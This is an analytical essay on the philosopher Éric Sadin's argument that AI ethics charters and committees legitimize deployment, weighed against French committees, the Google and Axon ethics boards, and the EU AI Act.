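# Éric Sadin's critique of AI ethics charters and ethics committees

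## Éric Sadin and the ethics charters he objects to

Éric Sadin is a French writer and philosopher who has published critical books on digital technology since 2009. He objects to the charters of principles that companies and governments publish for artificial intelligence, and to the committees they appoint to advise on the moral questions it raises. Sadin considers these appeals to ethics a façade that reassures the public while AI systems enter workplaces, schools and hospitals without anyone asking whether they should. This is a harsh criticism of people who believe they are setting limits, and it rests on an account of what AI does to human judgement that Sadin developed over several books.

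### The books

Sadin edited *éc/artS*, a journal on artistic practice and new technologies, from 1999 to 2003, according to *Éric Sadin* (2019), a profile by the Berlin arts centre HKW. His early books on technology covered prediction on the web (*La Société de l'anticipation*, 2011), the growing hold of digital systems over people and things (*L'Humanité augmentée*, 2013) and the capture of personal data (*La Vie algorithmique*, 2015). In *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016), he attacked Silicon Valley's business model and world view.

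Sadin's most relevant book here is *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), subtitled "anatomy of a radical anti-humanism". Sutherland (2025) points out in *Technocritique and its limits* that the title alludes to *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954) by Jacques Ellul, the French thinker who described technique as a self-perpetuating logic of efficiency that needs nobody to steer it. Sadin owes Ellul a great deal, but in his account somebody does steer technique and can be argued with. He told Carmona (2020), who interviewed him for the Argentine newspaper Clarín, that technique as a relatively autonomous field has disappeared and that economic interests now dictate its course.

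*Faire sécession* (2021) moved from diagnosis to what people might do in response, and *La Vie spectrale* (2023) took up life lived increasingly through screens and AI. L'échappée published two more of Sadin's books within a fortnight in October 2025. It presents *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* as a book about generative AI, which produces text and images. *Penser à temps* is a cheap paperback of his articles and interviews from 2013 onwards.

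Sutherland cites a judgement that Sadin is the most outspoken and most often quoted critic of Silicon Valley in the French news media, and adds that English-language scholars have seldom discussed him. L'échappée reports that three of his books have each sold more than 15,000 copies. Abroad, his following is strongest in Latin America. The Argentine firm Caja Negra published *L'Humanité augmentée* in Spanish in 2017, the Silicon Valley book in 2018 and the AI book in 2020. Carmona reports an enthusiastic welcome from Argentine critics and readers. This is evidence of his reputation more than of his sales, but L'échappée also singles out Latin America.

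As a result, much of what circulates in languages other than French comes from interviews, some of which were translated from French into Spanish and then into Portuguese. The wording can be partly checked, because Sadin told Carmona in July 2020, at times almost sentence for sentence, what he had told Jardinet (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*, an English-language interview for the software developers' site DZone. He evidently reuses set phrases, so the key ones are probably close to his own words even where one translator writes "injunctive" and another "imperative".

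### A truth that calls for obedience

Sadin argues that for a long time digital technology stored, sorted and retrieved information, which people interpreted for themselves. He dates the change to about 2010, when systems began to assess situations and report what is really going on. His examples include the navigation app Waze, which picks the best route, and automated medical diagnosis. In an article for the Argentine daily Página/12, Sadin (2018) called this ability an "aletheic" power, from *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth in the sense of bringing to light what appearances hide. He also calls it, more plainly, the enunciation of truth.

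Sadin uses a distinction between exactness and truth to explain how stating a result can become giving an order. He told Carmona that an exact statement aims to reproduce a state of affairs, while a truth, once stated, calls on people to adjust to it by acting. A thermometer reading would be exact in this sense. "This applicant is a bad risk" would be a truth, because a bank that receives it is expected to act on it. In an interview with Eduardo Febbro, published in Portuguese by the Brazilian institute IHU (2020), Sadin compared the effect to religious dogma, which also demands obedience. The 2018 book makes the same argument more carefully, saying in Sutherland's translation that the results have a truth value "insofar as corresponding actions must then be initiated". Speed adds to the pressure, since slow human examination looks like an indulgence when a system answers at once.

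Sadin's argument is logically weaker than he makes it sound, since many accurate statements oblige nobody to do anything, and drivers can ignore Waze. But he does identify a social fact. When a system seems more expert than the person reading its output and works much faster, disagreeing with it takes courage, as well as time that a job may not allow.

Sadin uses the term "injunctive turn" for the wider shift from technologies that inform people to technologies that tell them what to do. The mildest of its levels is incitement, as when a sports-coaching app suggests a food supplement, which the user can ignore. The next is prescription, as when a bank's software reviews a loan application or a recruiter's software picks the candidates. Cortes (2020), writing on Sadin in the Spanish newspaper El País, describes a woman doing a job interview on her phone. She taps a red dot and spells the alphabet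 while an animated penguin asks the questions. Without having seen or heard a human being, she then gets a notification that she will not go on to the next round.

Sadin finds the harshest level, coercion, in the workplace. He told Febbro that Amazon employees now take their orders from signals instead of from a boss, which reduces them to robots of flesh and blood.

These cases differ not only in severity but also in who can refuse. The coaching app's advice goes to the person it concerns, who can easily ignore it. The loan score goes to the bank, which can overrule it, while the applicant lives with the result. The warehouse signal goes to a worker who may risk the job by disobeying. Sadin puts all three on one scale because he thinks that in each of them the free exercise of judgement gives way to protocols that steer what people do. He told Jardinet that "human-machine complementarity"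 is a fable, because the better the automated expertise gets, the less human evaluation counts.

How far things have moved up the scale is an empirical question, but in these interviews Sadin mostly asserts an answer. He told Febbro that nobody today believes that humans decide who gets credit, which is a claim about what people believe, and he gave no figures for what banks do.

Generative AI has since shifted Sadin's emphasis from who makes decisions to whether people will keep the abilities needed to make them. His 2018 book predicted, in a passage that Sutherland quotes, that chatbots and virtual assistants would become "almost exclusive interfaces" between people and the world, which seemed fanciful then but no longer does. In an interview with Libération (2025), he called the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 a complete change of paradigm, because people now had tools that could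 take over forming their sentences and thoughts.

### Charters by the hundred

An ethics charter is a published list of principles that an organisation says will guide how it builds or uses AI. It usually has no legal force. Companies, universities, regulators, non-profits and campaign groups all write charters.

The best numbers from France come from *Mapping AI Ethics*, a 2024 study by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues from the engineering school Télécom Paris. They reviewed 730 documents listed in earlier surveys and inventories. They excluded 53 that they could not access, 69 that were drafts or not in English, 98 that did not discuss AI and its ethics, and 74 that were not prescriptive in the study's sense, a group that included binding texts. That left 436 documents. The true total must be higher, since the count omits documents written only in French, Chinese or other languages, and any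 that the earlier surveys missed.

It is harder to say when the flood began, though people often date it to about 2016. Gornet and colleagues speak of several hundred documents since the early 2010s but give no count by year. An earlier survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues covered more than 80 documents published through 2019, but it used different criteria, so the figures of 80 and 436 can't be used to calculate a growth rate. One marker in French law is a 2016 statute on the digital economy and digital rights, which gave France's data protection authority the task of leading reflection on the ethical questions that digital technologies raise, according to CNIL's *Évènement air 2026* (2026).

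About a fifth of the 436 charters run to more than 10,000 words. Across the whole set, far more charters deal with trust and transparency than with freedom and autonomy, which matters here because Sadin says autonomy of judgement is at stake. When Gornet and colleagues sorted the documents by theme, 279 came up under trust, 257 under transparency and 25 under freedom and autonomy. The exact ratio is unreliable because the sorting depends on lists of keywords, some of them very loose (the word "showing" counts towards transparency), but the gap is wide.

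Gornet and colleagues also make a point similar to Sadin's in a footnote. They explain that they use the term "AI ethics" because it is common, not because they endorse it. They say the term assumes that AI can be made ethical, and so rules out the option of not using AI.

### Who sits on the committees

An ethics committee is a body that a state, company or research institution appoints to advise on the moral questions a technology raises. France has many, including a national one for digital technology that was set up after a report that shaped French AI policy.

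Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave the job to Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, who worked on it from September 2017 to March 2018. His team included a researcher from the computing institute Inria, officials of the national digital council and an engineer from the defence procurement agency (Villani, 2018). They heard 450 people, and another 1,600 took part in a public consultation. The report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("giving meaning to artificial intelligence"), came out on 28 March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron gave a speech on AI the next day (Besse, Garivier and colleagues, *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*). It covered ethics alongside research, jobs, inclusion and the environment, but put the economy first. *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (Mission Villani, 2018) opens with an economic policy built on data and with how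 France and Europe can find a place beside the United States and China. The report's subtitle promised "a national and European strategy" for AI, which more or less assumes that there will be AI.

In December 2019, on the prime minister's initiative, France set up a pilot committee on digital ethics under the CCNE, the much older national ethics committee for the life sciences and health. The pilot produced nine opinions, some jointly with the CCNE, on subjects such as chatbots, automated vehicles, facial recognition and generative AI. A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced it with a permanent body, which CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) presented as the first national committee of its kind in the world. The new body is now called the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique, or CCNEN. It can choose its own questions or take them from the president, ministers,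 universities and certain foundations. It issues opinions and recommendations and organises public debates, but it cannot forbid anything.

Macron appointed the chair, the computer scientist Claude Kirchner, in February 2025. The prime minister named the twenty members that September on a report from the minister for the economy, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty", according to Ministère de l'Économie's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2025). CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) lists who proposed each member. Ministers proposed seven, and academies, research bodies, courts and public authorities chose nearly all the rest. The two seats that the 2024 rules reserve for civil society went to a magistrate and the public affairs director of a health insurance mutual.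 Another member belongs to a trade union's working group on AI and sits on the board of the postal group La Poste. Members are unpaid and, according to the committee, fully independent of the institutions that proposed them.

The same people often serve on several of these committees. Kirchner chaired Inria's own ethics committee from 2012 to 2018, then a commission on research ethics in computing, then the national pilot. The present chair of the Inria committee is a member of the CCNEN, and so is the chair of the equivalent committee at France's atomic energy commission. Such bodies evidently existed in research institutes before 2016 and spread into government later. The education ministry now has a committee for data and digital uses in schools, whose members appear in Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Biographies des membres du Comité d'éthique sur les données* (2026).

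Some of Kirchner's statements closely fit Sadin's suspicion that ethics committees exist only to ease the adoption of technology. In CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025), the committee's new chair called digital ethics a vehicle of trust, social cohesion and competitiveness. Seven months later he called ethics an aid to progress and the opposite of a brake. But CCNE et CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), a joint opinion issued in April on devices that read or alter brain activity, recommends banning invasive ones outside medical use. That recommendation counts against the suspicion, though parliament would have to impose the ban.

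The title of a French expert report of November 2026 on generative AI, *Protéger sans empêcher* ("protect without preventing"), expresses the same double aim. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that the experts want a risk assessment before any such system for the general public goes on the market. This assessment calls deployment into question if a product can fail it, but if every product eventually passes, it eases deployment by certifying them. Sadin charges that charters and committees ease deployment while claiming credit for questioning it.

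## How appeals to ethics are said to legitimize deployment

Sadin made the argument in two short texts a year apart, the article that Sadin (2018) wrote for Página/12 and the interview he gave to Jardinet in February 2019. He didn't set it out in steps, but together the two texts amount to this:

1. "Ethics" has no fixed content, and each speaker fills the word as it suits them.
2. In practice one reading has won. Ethics has come to mean protecting individuals against abuses of power, so discussion turns to personal data and privacy, and lately to bias.
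3. The people who invoke ethics are often the people who build the systems. It clears their conscience and costs them little.
4. Nobody examines the handing over of human judgement to machines, which matters most, and deployment goes ahead with moral approval.

The words "with moral approval" are partly a reconstruction. Sadin writes that new ways of living and organising never face an ethical test, though they should, and he calls the engineers' talk of ethics a façade. He doesn't say outright in either text that ethics *legitimizes* deployment, though that is the natural way to join the two remarks. When he does speak of legitimizing AI, he points to other arguments. He told Jardinet that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, used medical advances to legitimize it. In *La inteligencia artificial* (2019), an excerpt from his Silicon Valley book, he gives first place to the promise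 that humans and machines will complement each other.

Neither text names a charter or a committee, so applying the argument to them is an inference, though a reasonable one, since organisations write down their appeals to ethics in charters. *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026), the Spanish edition of his book on generative AI, devotes a chapter to the "great illusion" of regulation, but no chapter title mentions charters or committees.

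### The joker in the pack

Sadin compares ethics to a wildcard (*coringa*, the joker in a pack of cards, in the Portuguese translation) that people play according to their own leanings. Anna Jobin, the sociologist behind the earlier survey of charters, partly supports him. According to *Towards a convergence of AI ethics*, published by the Paris arts centre Gaîté Lyrique, she argues that no ethical principle appears in all the declarations, despite some apparent convergence. Alberto Romele's 2024 study of the press similarly treats "ethics of AI" as a floating signifier, an expression whose meaning depends on who uses it.

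If everyone defines "ethics" as they like, it is odd that they all end up talking about data protection. Sadin presumably means that the word is open to many meanings in principle but that one has prevailed. Jobin's finding supports the first claim but makes the second harder to believe.

Sadin takes the term "negative liberty" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who in a 1958 lecture distinguished it, as freedom from interference by others, from positive liberty, or being one's own master. Someone who may go anywhere but does whatever a phone suggests has negative liberty but arguably lacks positive liberty. Sadin uses the term narrowly, for the protection of individual rights against potentially abusive claims of power. He thinks reading ethics this way explains why discussions of it turn into endless questions about personal data. Privacy rules keep other people out of someone's affairs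 but don't address decisions that the person willingly hands over.

This diagnosis fits privacy but fits bias rather badly, because complaints about bias concern unequal treatment and have little to do with liberty of either kind. Bias appears only in the 2019 interview, where Sadin told Jardinet that it matters because it can lead to discrimination, but that removing it would leave the automated enunciation of truth unchanged.

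Negative liberty is also a stronger idea than Sadin suggests. A warehouse worker who must follow a signal or lose the job arguably suffers interference in the ordinary sense. The idea doesn't cover milder cases, where people enjoy taking the advice. For those, Sadin needs something like positive liberty, which Berlin distrusted because rulers can claim to know what people's true selves want. Sadin doesn't propose to rule anybody, but in the introduction to *El desierto de nosotros mismos* he laments that nobody responded to generative AI by calling for an outright ban. He also describes the hundreds of millions of people who took it up as having succumbed to its charms, and Berlin would ask who is entitled to tell them so.

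### Conscience at little cost

Sadin made the remark about conscience when Jardinet asked about Elon Musk's warnings that AI might destroy humanity. He replied that Musk and the engineers recruited by the digital industry keep repeating that the machine must serve man, while they go on increasing the expertise of their systems "without regard for the consequences". He was talking about engineers, but the remark extends easily to a company that publishes principles for its own products. It fits France's national digital ethics committee less well, because public bodies rather than AI companies put forward most of its members.

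Interested parties can write good rules, so their motives are weak evidence against the rules they write. Sadin's phrase "at little cost" is more useful, because a principle that costs a company nothing doesn't show the public how the company will behave when money is at stake. This part of the argument could be tested by looking for things that companies gave up because of their principles, such as a profitable product.

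### A hiring machine with nothing wrong with it

The automated job interview that Sadin discussed with Cortes ran on a platform called Pymetrics. Sadin's complaints about it were modest. He conceded that it was more efficient, then asked what would happen to an applicant who stammers but could do the job well, or one who answers slowly because she thinks before she speaks. These are complaints about mistakes, which a company can try to correct, so his argument is easier to judge by considering a better machine.

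Suppose a company's software picks 100 of 1,000 job applicants. It picks 60 of the 600 women, 40 of the 400 men, and 5 of the 50 applicants who stammer, which is 10% of every group checked. All the applicants agreed beforehand to the use of their data. Those rejected get an explanation, for example that they reacted to a red dot more slowly than employees who went on to do well. A reviewer using a charter that covers privacy, bias and transparency approves the system.

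One could quibble with the review on its own terms. Equal rates don't show that the right hundred people got through, because a lottery would also pick about a tenth of each group. Consent means little when the alternative is not applying. But even if the company dealt with these problems, the reviewer would still not have asked whether a machine should be ranking people for jobs.

Sadin asks this because of his view of work. He told Cortes that work is collective, with several people reaching decisions from different opinions, and that an organisation run by algorithms leaves no room for disagreement. Recruiters who disagree about an applicant can persuade each other, but they have much less to discuss if the software sends them only a list of a hundred names.

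Someone who asked the question might still choose the machine. At five minutes per application, a person would need 83 hours to read all 1,000, so the software may well be replacing a tired recruiter who skims CVs and has unmeasured prejudices. Sadin doesn't make this comparison. His argument depends only on the claim that somebody should make it before the company buys the system, and in this example the company got its approval without anyone making it.

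### Charters that go further than privacy

Real charters can be broader than the one in the example. The Montréal Declaration, unveiled on 4 December 2018 after a public consultation, has ten principles. *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* (Martin, 2021) lists them as well-being, respect for autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Only one of the ten is about privacy, and bias would fall mainly under equity and inclusion.

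A reviewer could use the autonomy principle to ask whether the hiring software leaves recruiters and applicants less able to decide for themselves, and the democratic participation principle to ask whether the staff had any say before the company bought it. So the claim that ethics stops at privacy and bias is not true in general. Sadin's article appeared nine months before the Declaration. This partly excuses the article, but in the interview, published two months after the Declaration, he said that people who want to be vigilant "always come to the issue of personal data".

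In its 2023 opinion on generative AI, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative*, the French pilot committee on digital ethics (CNPEN) also went beyond data protection to address copyright, legal liability and the environment. Covering more topics doesn't answer Sadin's critique, though, because a committee can discuss copyright and energy use at length while assuming that people will use the system.

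The timing also supports the criticism by Sadin, who had complained to Jardinet about people who would rather advance first and think afterwards. The minister for digital affairs requested the committee's opinion on 20 February 2023, less than three months after the launch of ChatGPT, when the public was already using it.

The count by Gornet and colleagues, in which freedom and autonomy ranked far below transparency, supports a weaker claim, that charters seldom address autonomy. Even a charter that lists autonomy may let the reviewer treat it as one more condition for the system to meet.

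### From an unasked question to approval

Even if most reviewers skip the question of whether to use a system at all, companies might have deployed it without any appeal to ethics. To show that ethics legitimizes deployment, Sadin would need evidence, for instance, that people accept a system more readily once they hear that an ethics committee has looked at it, or that managers buy software they would otherwise have turned down. He offers no such evidence in these two texts.

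Sadin's later writing offers convenience as a rival explanation for why people adopt AI. The introduction to *El desierto de nosotros mismos* opens with a fable in which some nightingales announce the invention of automata that can sing for them, and nearly all the others rush to use them, delighted to be spared the effort. Sadin explains the success of ChatGPT in the same way, arguing that people have spent two centuries giving up their abilities in exchange for comfort. The nightingales get no reassurance from an ethics committee and don't seem to need any. If convenience explains why people adopt AI, ethical language may have little to do with it.

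The charge is more plausible where an institution chooses a system on other people's behalf. A hospital or an employer has to justify its choice to patients or staff who might have chosen differently, and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee helps it do so.

Éric Martin, who teaches at a college in Québec, makes a fuller case without mentioning Sadin. He argues that AI ethics produces "social acceptability" for a development that everyone involved treats as inevitable, and he calls this ethics an alibi. Sadin doesn't use the word "alibi" in either of his two texts, but "the alibi charge" is a convenient name for his claim too.

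Starting from the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, Martin argues that after Auschwitz and Hiroshima, industrial societies could no longer trust technology blindly but could not bring themselves to give it up. On this account, they created more ethics committees and university chairs to answer people's fears without slowing technological development. Experts then discuss how to program a driverless car without ever asking whether anyone should build one. Martin takes from the Québec sociologist Michel Freitag the idea that such experts supply values after the fact to a process that values no longer govern. One part of a university builds the systems while the philosophy department writes the ethical framework.

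Martin's account avoids a weakness in Sadin's because it does not require anyone to have a guilty conscience. In Martin's account, a sincere ethicist legitimizes deployment just as well as an insincere one, and probably better.

Martin also gives specific examples. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who launched the Montréal Declaration project in 2017, worked closely with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, became an associate member of the AI institute Mila and served with Bengio on the federal government's advisory council on AI. The city's investment agency, Montréal International, advertised Montréal's concern for ethics to AI companies. The founder of a Silicon Valley venture fund that was opening an office there said this interest in ethics would attract talent far better than competing on wages, which the city could not do successfully. This is good evidence that people put ethics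 to commercial use, but it doesn't show that anyone in Montréal became more willing to accept AI.

Martin's footnotes describe a contact-tracing app that Mila developed during the Covid pandemic with help from several Québec ethicists. One of them, Daniel Weinstock, said he was doubtful at first but was impressed by how the project protected privacy. The Canadian government rejected the app because, Martin says, the developers wanted to collect location data and a lot of health and demographic data. The ethicists' support fits the alibi charge, but the objection that stopped the app was about privacy, the concern that Sadin considers too narrow.

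Martin makes his theory difficult to refute. He suggests that the present system produces liberal ethics as its authorised form of criticism, so even an ethicist who objects loudly could count as evidence for him. The charge is more useful if some evidence can count against it, and an ethics review that led an organisation to abandon an AI system should surely count.

### Sadin's own ethics

Sadin has not given up on ethics. In the article where he calls the word a wildcard, he suggests it should mean that people decide freely on their own actions and that nobody is reduced to a commodity or to a body that responds to signals. An applicant tapping a red dot on a phone is an almost literal example of a body responding to signals.

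Sadin also wants people to reject devices that violate their integrity and dignity, and he told Cortes that systems that dictate workers' movements make a mockery of both. In the introduction to *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, he writes that the foremost moral duty is to defend the human capacity to act. So he objects to using ethics to set conditions on a system without ever considering whether to refuse it.

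This exposes Sadin to his own criticism, because dignity is at least as easy as ethics to give any meaning one likes, and any company can put it in a charter. Sutherland argues that Sadin relies on a largely unexamined humanism, which combines an appeal to natural right with an injunction to live fully and use one's faculties without hindrance, and objects that any technology looks like an obstacle by that standard. Pizarro Contreras (2020), in *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, a Chilean review of the 2018 book, reads the book as an attempt to found an ethics *against* AI, but finds its solution unconvincing and still too abstract.

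The principle about signals is Sadin's most useful one because we can say what it forbids. It forbids the Amazon warehouse as he describes it, but if read strictly, it also forbids traffic lights. He still needs to explain which signals degrade the people who follow them.

### An ethics that includes the choice of project

Manuel Zacklad, of the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris, and Antoinette Rouvroy, of the University of Namur, share much of Sadin's complaint in *L'éthique située de l'IA et ses controverses* (2022). They cite the Villani report as an example of a somewhat incantatory way of connecting ethics with AI. Sadin responds to empty talk of ethics by giving priority to political action, while Zacklad and Rouvroy keep the word "ethics" and widen its meaning to include the choice of what to build.

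They argue against what they call external ethics, which takes a project as given and assesses its impact against values fixed in advance. Their alternative, situated ethics, comes largely from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that values grow out of experience as people want something and then weigh what it takes to get it against what it brings them. If he is right, one team can't settle the facts about a system and leave the values to another. An ethical problem is then a reason to reopen the scientific and economic assumptions behind the project.

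Zacklad and Rouvroy's critique differs from Sadin's on the question of bias. They call the promise to fix bias through better design a strategic concession, because those who make it admit a fault to save the belief that an algorithm could be truly objective. Zacklad and Rouvroy don't think statistical outputs are true or false, and they care more about whether people can contest them. Sadin tends to grant that the machines are becoming more expert, but objects to the authority this gives them.

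Applied to the hiring software, their approach would examine what the speed of tapping a red dot measures and whether it has anything to do with the job before considering fairness between groups. They would also want the people affected to form what Dewey called a public, a group with full access to the facts that reaches a common judgement about its own affairs. That public would help select projects, design them and govern their use. If it decided against the software, it would be refusing deployment on ethical grounds, so the neglect Sadin complains of is not inherent in ethics.

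Zacklad and Rouvroy admit that this is harder in government-funded projects, which often aim at optimisation. It is also difficult in hiring, because the 900 people the software rejects don't know one another and had not yet applied when the company was deciding whether to buy the software.

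## Whether charters, committees and laws hold back deployment

A law can protect rejected job applicants even if they never meet and so can't form a public. But Sadin trusts laws no more than charters. In July 2020, Carmona asked him whether states, technology companies and algorithms should have the same standing before the law. Sadin replied that people are deplorably naive to trust regulation as a counterweight to technology. He said they suppose that legislators exist to protect them from abuses, when liberal democracies write laws to support the economy of data, platforms and AI, a regime he calls "ordoliberalism".

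### Laws written for the data economy

Ordoliberalism usually means a school of economic thought that grew up in Freiburg in the 1930s around the economist Walter Eucken and the jurist Franz Böhm. They wanted a strong state to write the rules of competition and keep private companies from gaining too much power, but not to direct the economy. By that standard, the state should prevent any platform from becoming big enough to shape the law. Küsters and Wörsdörfer (2024) use the term in the usual way in *À la recherche des « lois de la robotique »*, drawing on ordoliberal economics to argue for effective rules on large language models. Sadin keeps only the idea of a state that makes law for the sake of a market.

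Sadin told Carmona that governments want automation for themselves in schools, courts, transport and dealings with citizens, because it needs fewer staff and costs less, but he gave no example. He also objected to open data, the release of public records for anyone to reuse, because he thinks it hands the running of collective life to private companies. He could have cited the 2016 French statute that both put the data protection authority in charge of reflection on digital ethics and required public bodies to publish much of their data by default.

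By 2025 he had a fuller explanation. He told Libération that a coalition of four interests sustains AI: an industry that wants profit, politicians who see digital innovation as the bright future of capitalism, companies and public institutions that want to cut costs, and billions of people who enjoy the convenience. This is more believable than blaming servile politicians, but it weakens the accusation, because a parliament that lets voters keep a tool they like isn't obviously betraying them.

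*Le Désert de nous-mêmes* has a chapter on "the great illusion of regulation", about ten pages long in the Spanish edition. It follows a chapter on AI "fundamentalism" in a part entitled "Denouncing the factory of representations", which suggests that Sadin considers regulation a misleading picture of AI as well as a weak remedy. In the introduction, he regrets that nobody called for a ban on generative AI. This fits awkwardly with his criticism of regulation, since a ban is a law and someone has to enforce it. But he introduces the idea of politicians demanding a ban with the words "dreaming a little more", so he evidently never expected it. The most consistent reading is that he distrusts laws that set conditions for AI, and would welcome prohibitions but thinks legislators won't pass them. If so, any prohibitions that legislators do pass are evidence against his view.

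### Ethics as a way to avoid law

Ethics washing means using ethical language to improve an organisation's image or to avoid binding rules. People who accuse technology companies of it often want binding rules. In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, the Italian philosopher Tafani (2022) compares these companies' funding of AI ethics research to the tobacco industry's funding of science. She argues that technology companies have approved hundreds of similar, abstract declarations so that respect for people's rights depends on corporate goodwill instead of law.

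Her best example is the debate over whom a driverless car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. She compares it to designing an ethics for a dishwasher that keeps flooding the house, so that it chooses fairly whose room to flood. In the tests she cites, the cars hit a third of the cyclists who crossed their lane.

Tafani thinks machine learning predicts a person's conduct no better than astrology does, and that nobody should use it for decisions with legal, financial or social consequences. If so, authorities could take these systems off the market, as they already do with other defective products. Sadin can't appeal to product safety law so easily, because he thinks the machines are getting steadily more expert, and he objects to machines that work.

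Sadin and Tafani also disagree implicitly about whom the law serves. If companies publish charters to prevent legislation, they must expect legislation to harm their interests, which is hard to fit with Sadin's view that legislatures work on their behalf. Tafani partly reconciles the two positions with what she calls cultural capture, in which companies lead regulators to adopt the industry's views. She still concludes that people should press for legislation, and that getting it will probably take social conflict. Her claim that large technology companies fund almost all of AI ethics is too broad for France, where the state appoints the national committee.

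### What charters have changed

In the best-known experiment on the subject, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill studied the professional code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each posing an ethical choice at work. They told some participants to consider the code when deciding and left it out of the control group's instructions. The code had no observed effect on the answers.

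That result is limited evidence against codes. With 168 people split between two conditions, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and some participants may have agreed with the code before they read it. It also tested individuals answering hypothetical questions, whereas a company can attach procedures to a charter, such as a review that a product has to pass. The experiment has no bearing on Sadin's main claim because it didn't look at how the public reacts to a company that has a code.

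Google published AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The charter apparently contributed to Google's withdrawal, but the missing certifications make it impossible to say how much.

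In the same 2018 announcement, Google said it would continue working with the military in many other areas. This is close to what Sadin describes, because excluding a few uses made the rest easier to defend. Google deleted the list of exclusions in February 2025. It did not need approval from a court or regulator because the promise was voluntary.

### Committees, ignored and obeyed

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

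Google's ethics council never met, so it neither restrained nor approved anything. It therefore doesn't prove that such committees are for show, though people often cite it as proof. If Google wanted the council to provide reassurance, it had the opposite effect.

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better case because its ethics board lasted long enough for the company to follow some of its advice and reject some. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. This advice was about whether to deploy a system at all, and it stopped a product. Three years later the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company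 paused the project.

The earlier advice has since lost its effect. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces.

Axon's ethics board could not forbid anything, so its leverage presumably came from the credibility it gave the company, which Axon would lose if the members resigned. Sadin treats legitimation as the opposite of restraint, but this board could restrain Axon partly because it gave the company legitimacy, at least while its members were willing to leave.

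Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, has chaired the ethics committees of France's national research centre, the CNRS, and of its public employment agency, and sat on the national pilot committee. In *Éthique du numérique et de l'intelligence artificielle*, Ganascia (2021) argues that ethics is reflection on how to act well, that it comes before law, and that legislating is the job of parliaments, not committees. On this view, nobody should judge a committee by the number of projects it has blocked.

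He also thinks nobody can decide in advance what is wrong with a technology, because nobody can foresee all its uses. A camera that identifies passers-by in the street without their knowledge calls for debate, but few people mind one that unlocks their own computer. Sadin could accept this, since he too objects to particular devices, but his case against generative AI is much broader.

The talk is a strange defence of what committees have actually done. Ganascia says that many of them have tried to write heavy rules, borrowed from medical ethics, which proved both constraining and ineffective. Their principles conflict, as when transparency requires someone to disclose what privacy protects, and he says the committees offer no way to choose between them. He also complains that they do not denounce truly shocking projects, such as Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's plans to connect brains to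 computers. The joint opinion of April 2026 partly answers this complaint by recommending a ban on invasive devices outside medicine, though it took five years and is still a recommendation. It is also consistent with his proviso that such devices may help patients recover from a stroke.

### The AI Act, postponed and extended

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most important test of Sadin's view of law. Its first article seems to prove him right, because one purpose it gives for the Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The Act's supporters often defend it in similar terms. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, argues that rules graded by risk, and "sandboxes" where companies try out systems under supervision, can enable technical breakthroughs while protecting rights.

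However, the Act has banned some uses of AI outright since February 2025. These include predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet, and reading people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes systems for hiring and credit scoring, two of Sadin's favourite examples, as "high-risk" and lets companies sell and use them under certain conditions.

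An employer could not lawfully use the red-dot hiring software if it inferred applicants' emotions from their faces. Because it measures how fast they react, it would instead count as high-risk. The maker would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data and design it so that a person can oversee it, and the employer would have to tell applicants about it.

The duty of oversight comes close to Sadin's main worry, that a machine's statement can work as an order. Overseers must be able to disregard the output, and the Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely on it automatically, so the legislators did notice the problem. They responded by requiring better-informed overseers, but no condition obliges anyone to consider whether a machine should be ranking the applicants in the first place.

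These duties were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. European companies had lobbied for a pause, but the European Commission rejected it, according to a July 2025 report in ActuIA, a French trade publication. A year later the EU granted much of what they had asked for. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had taken effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

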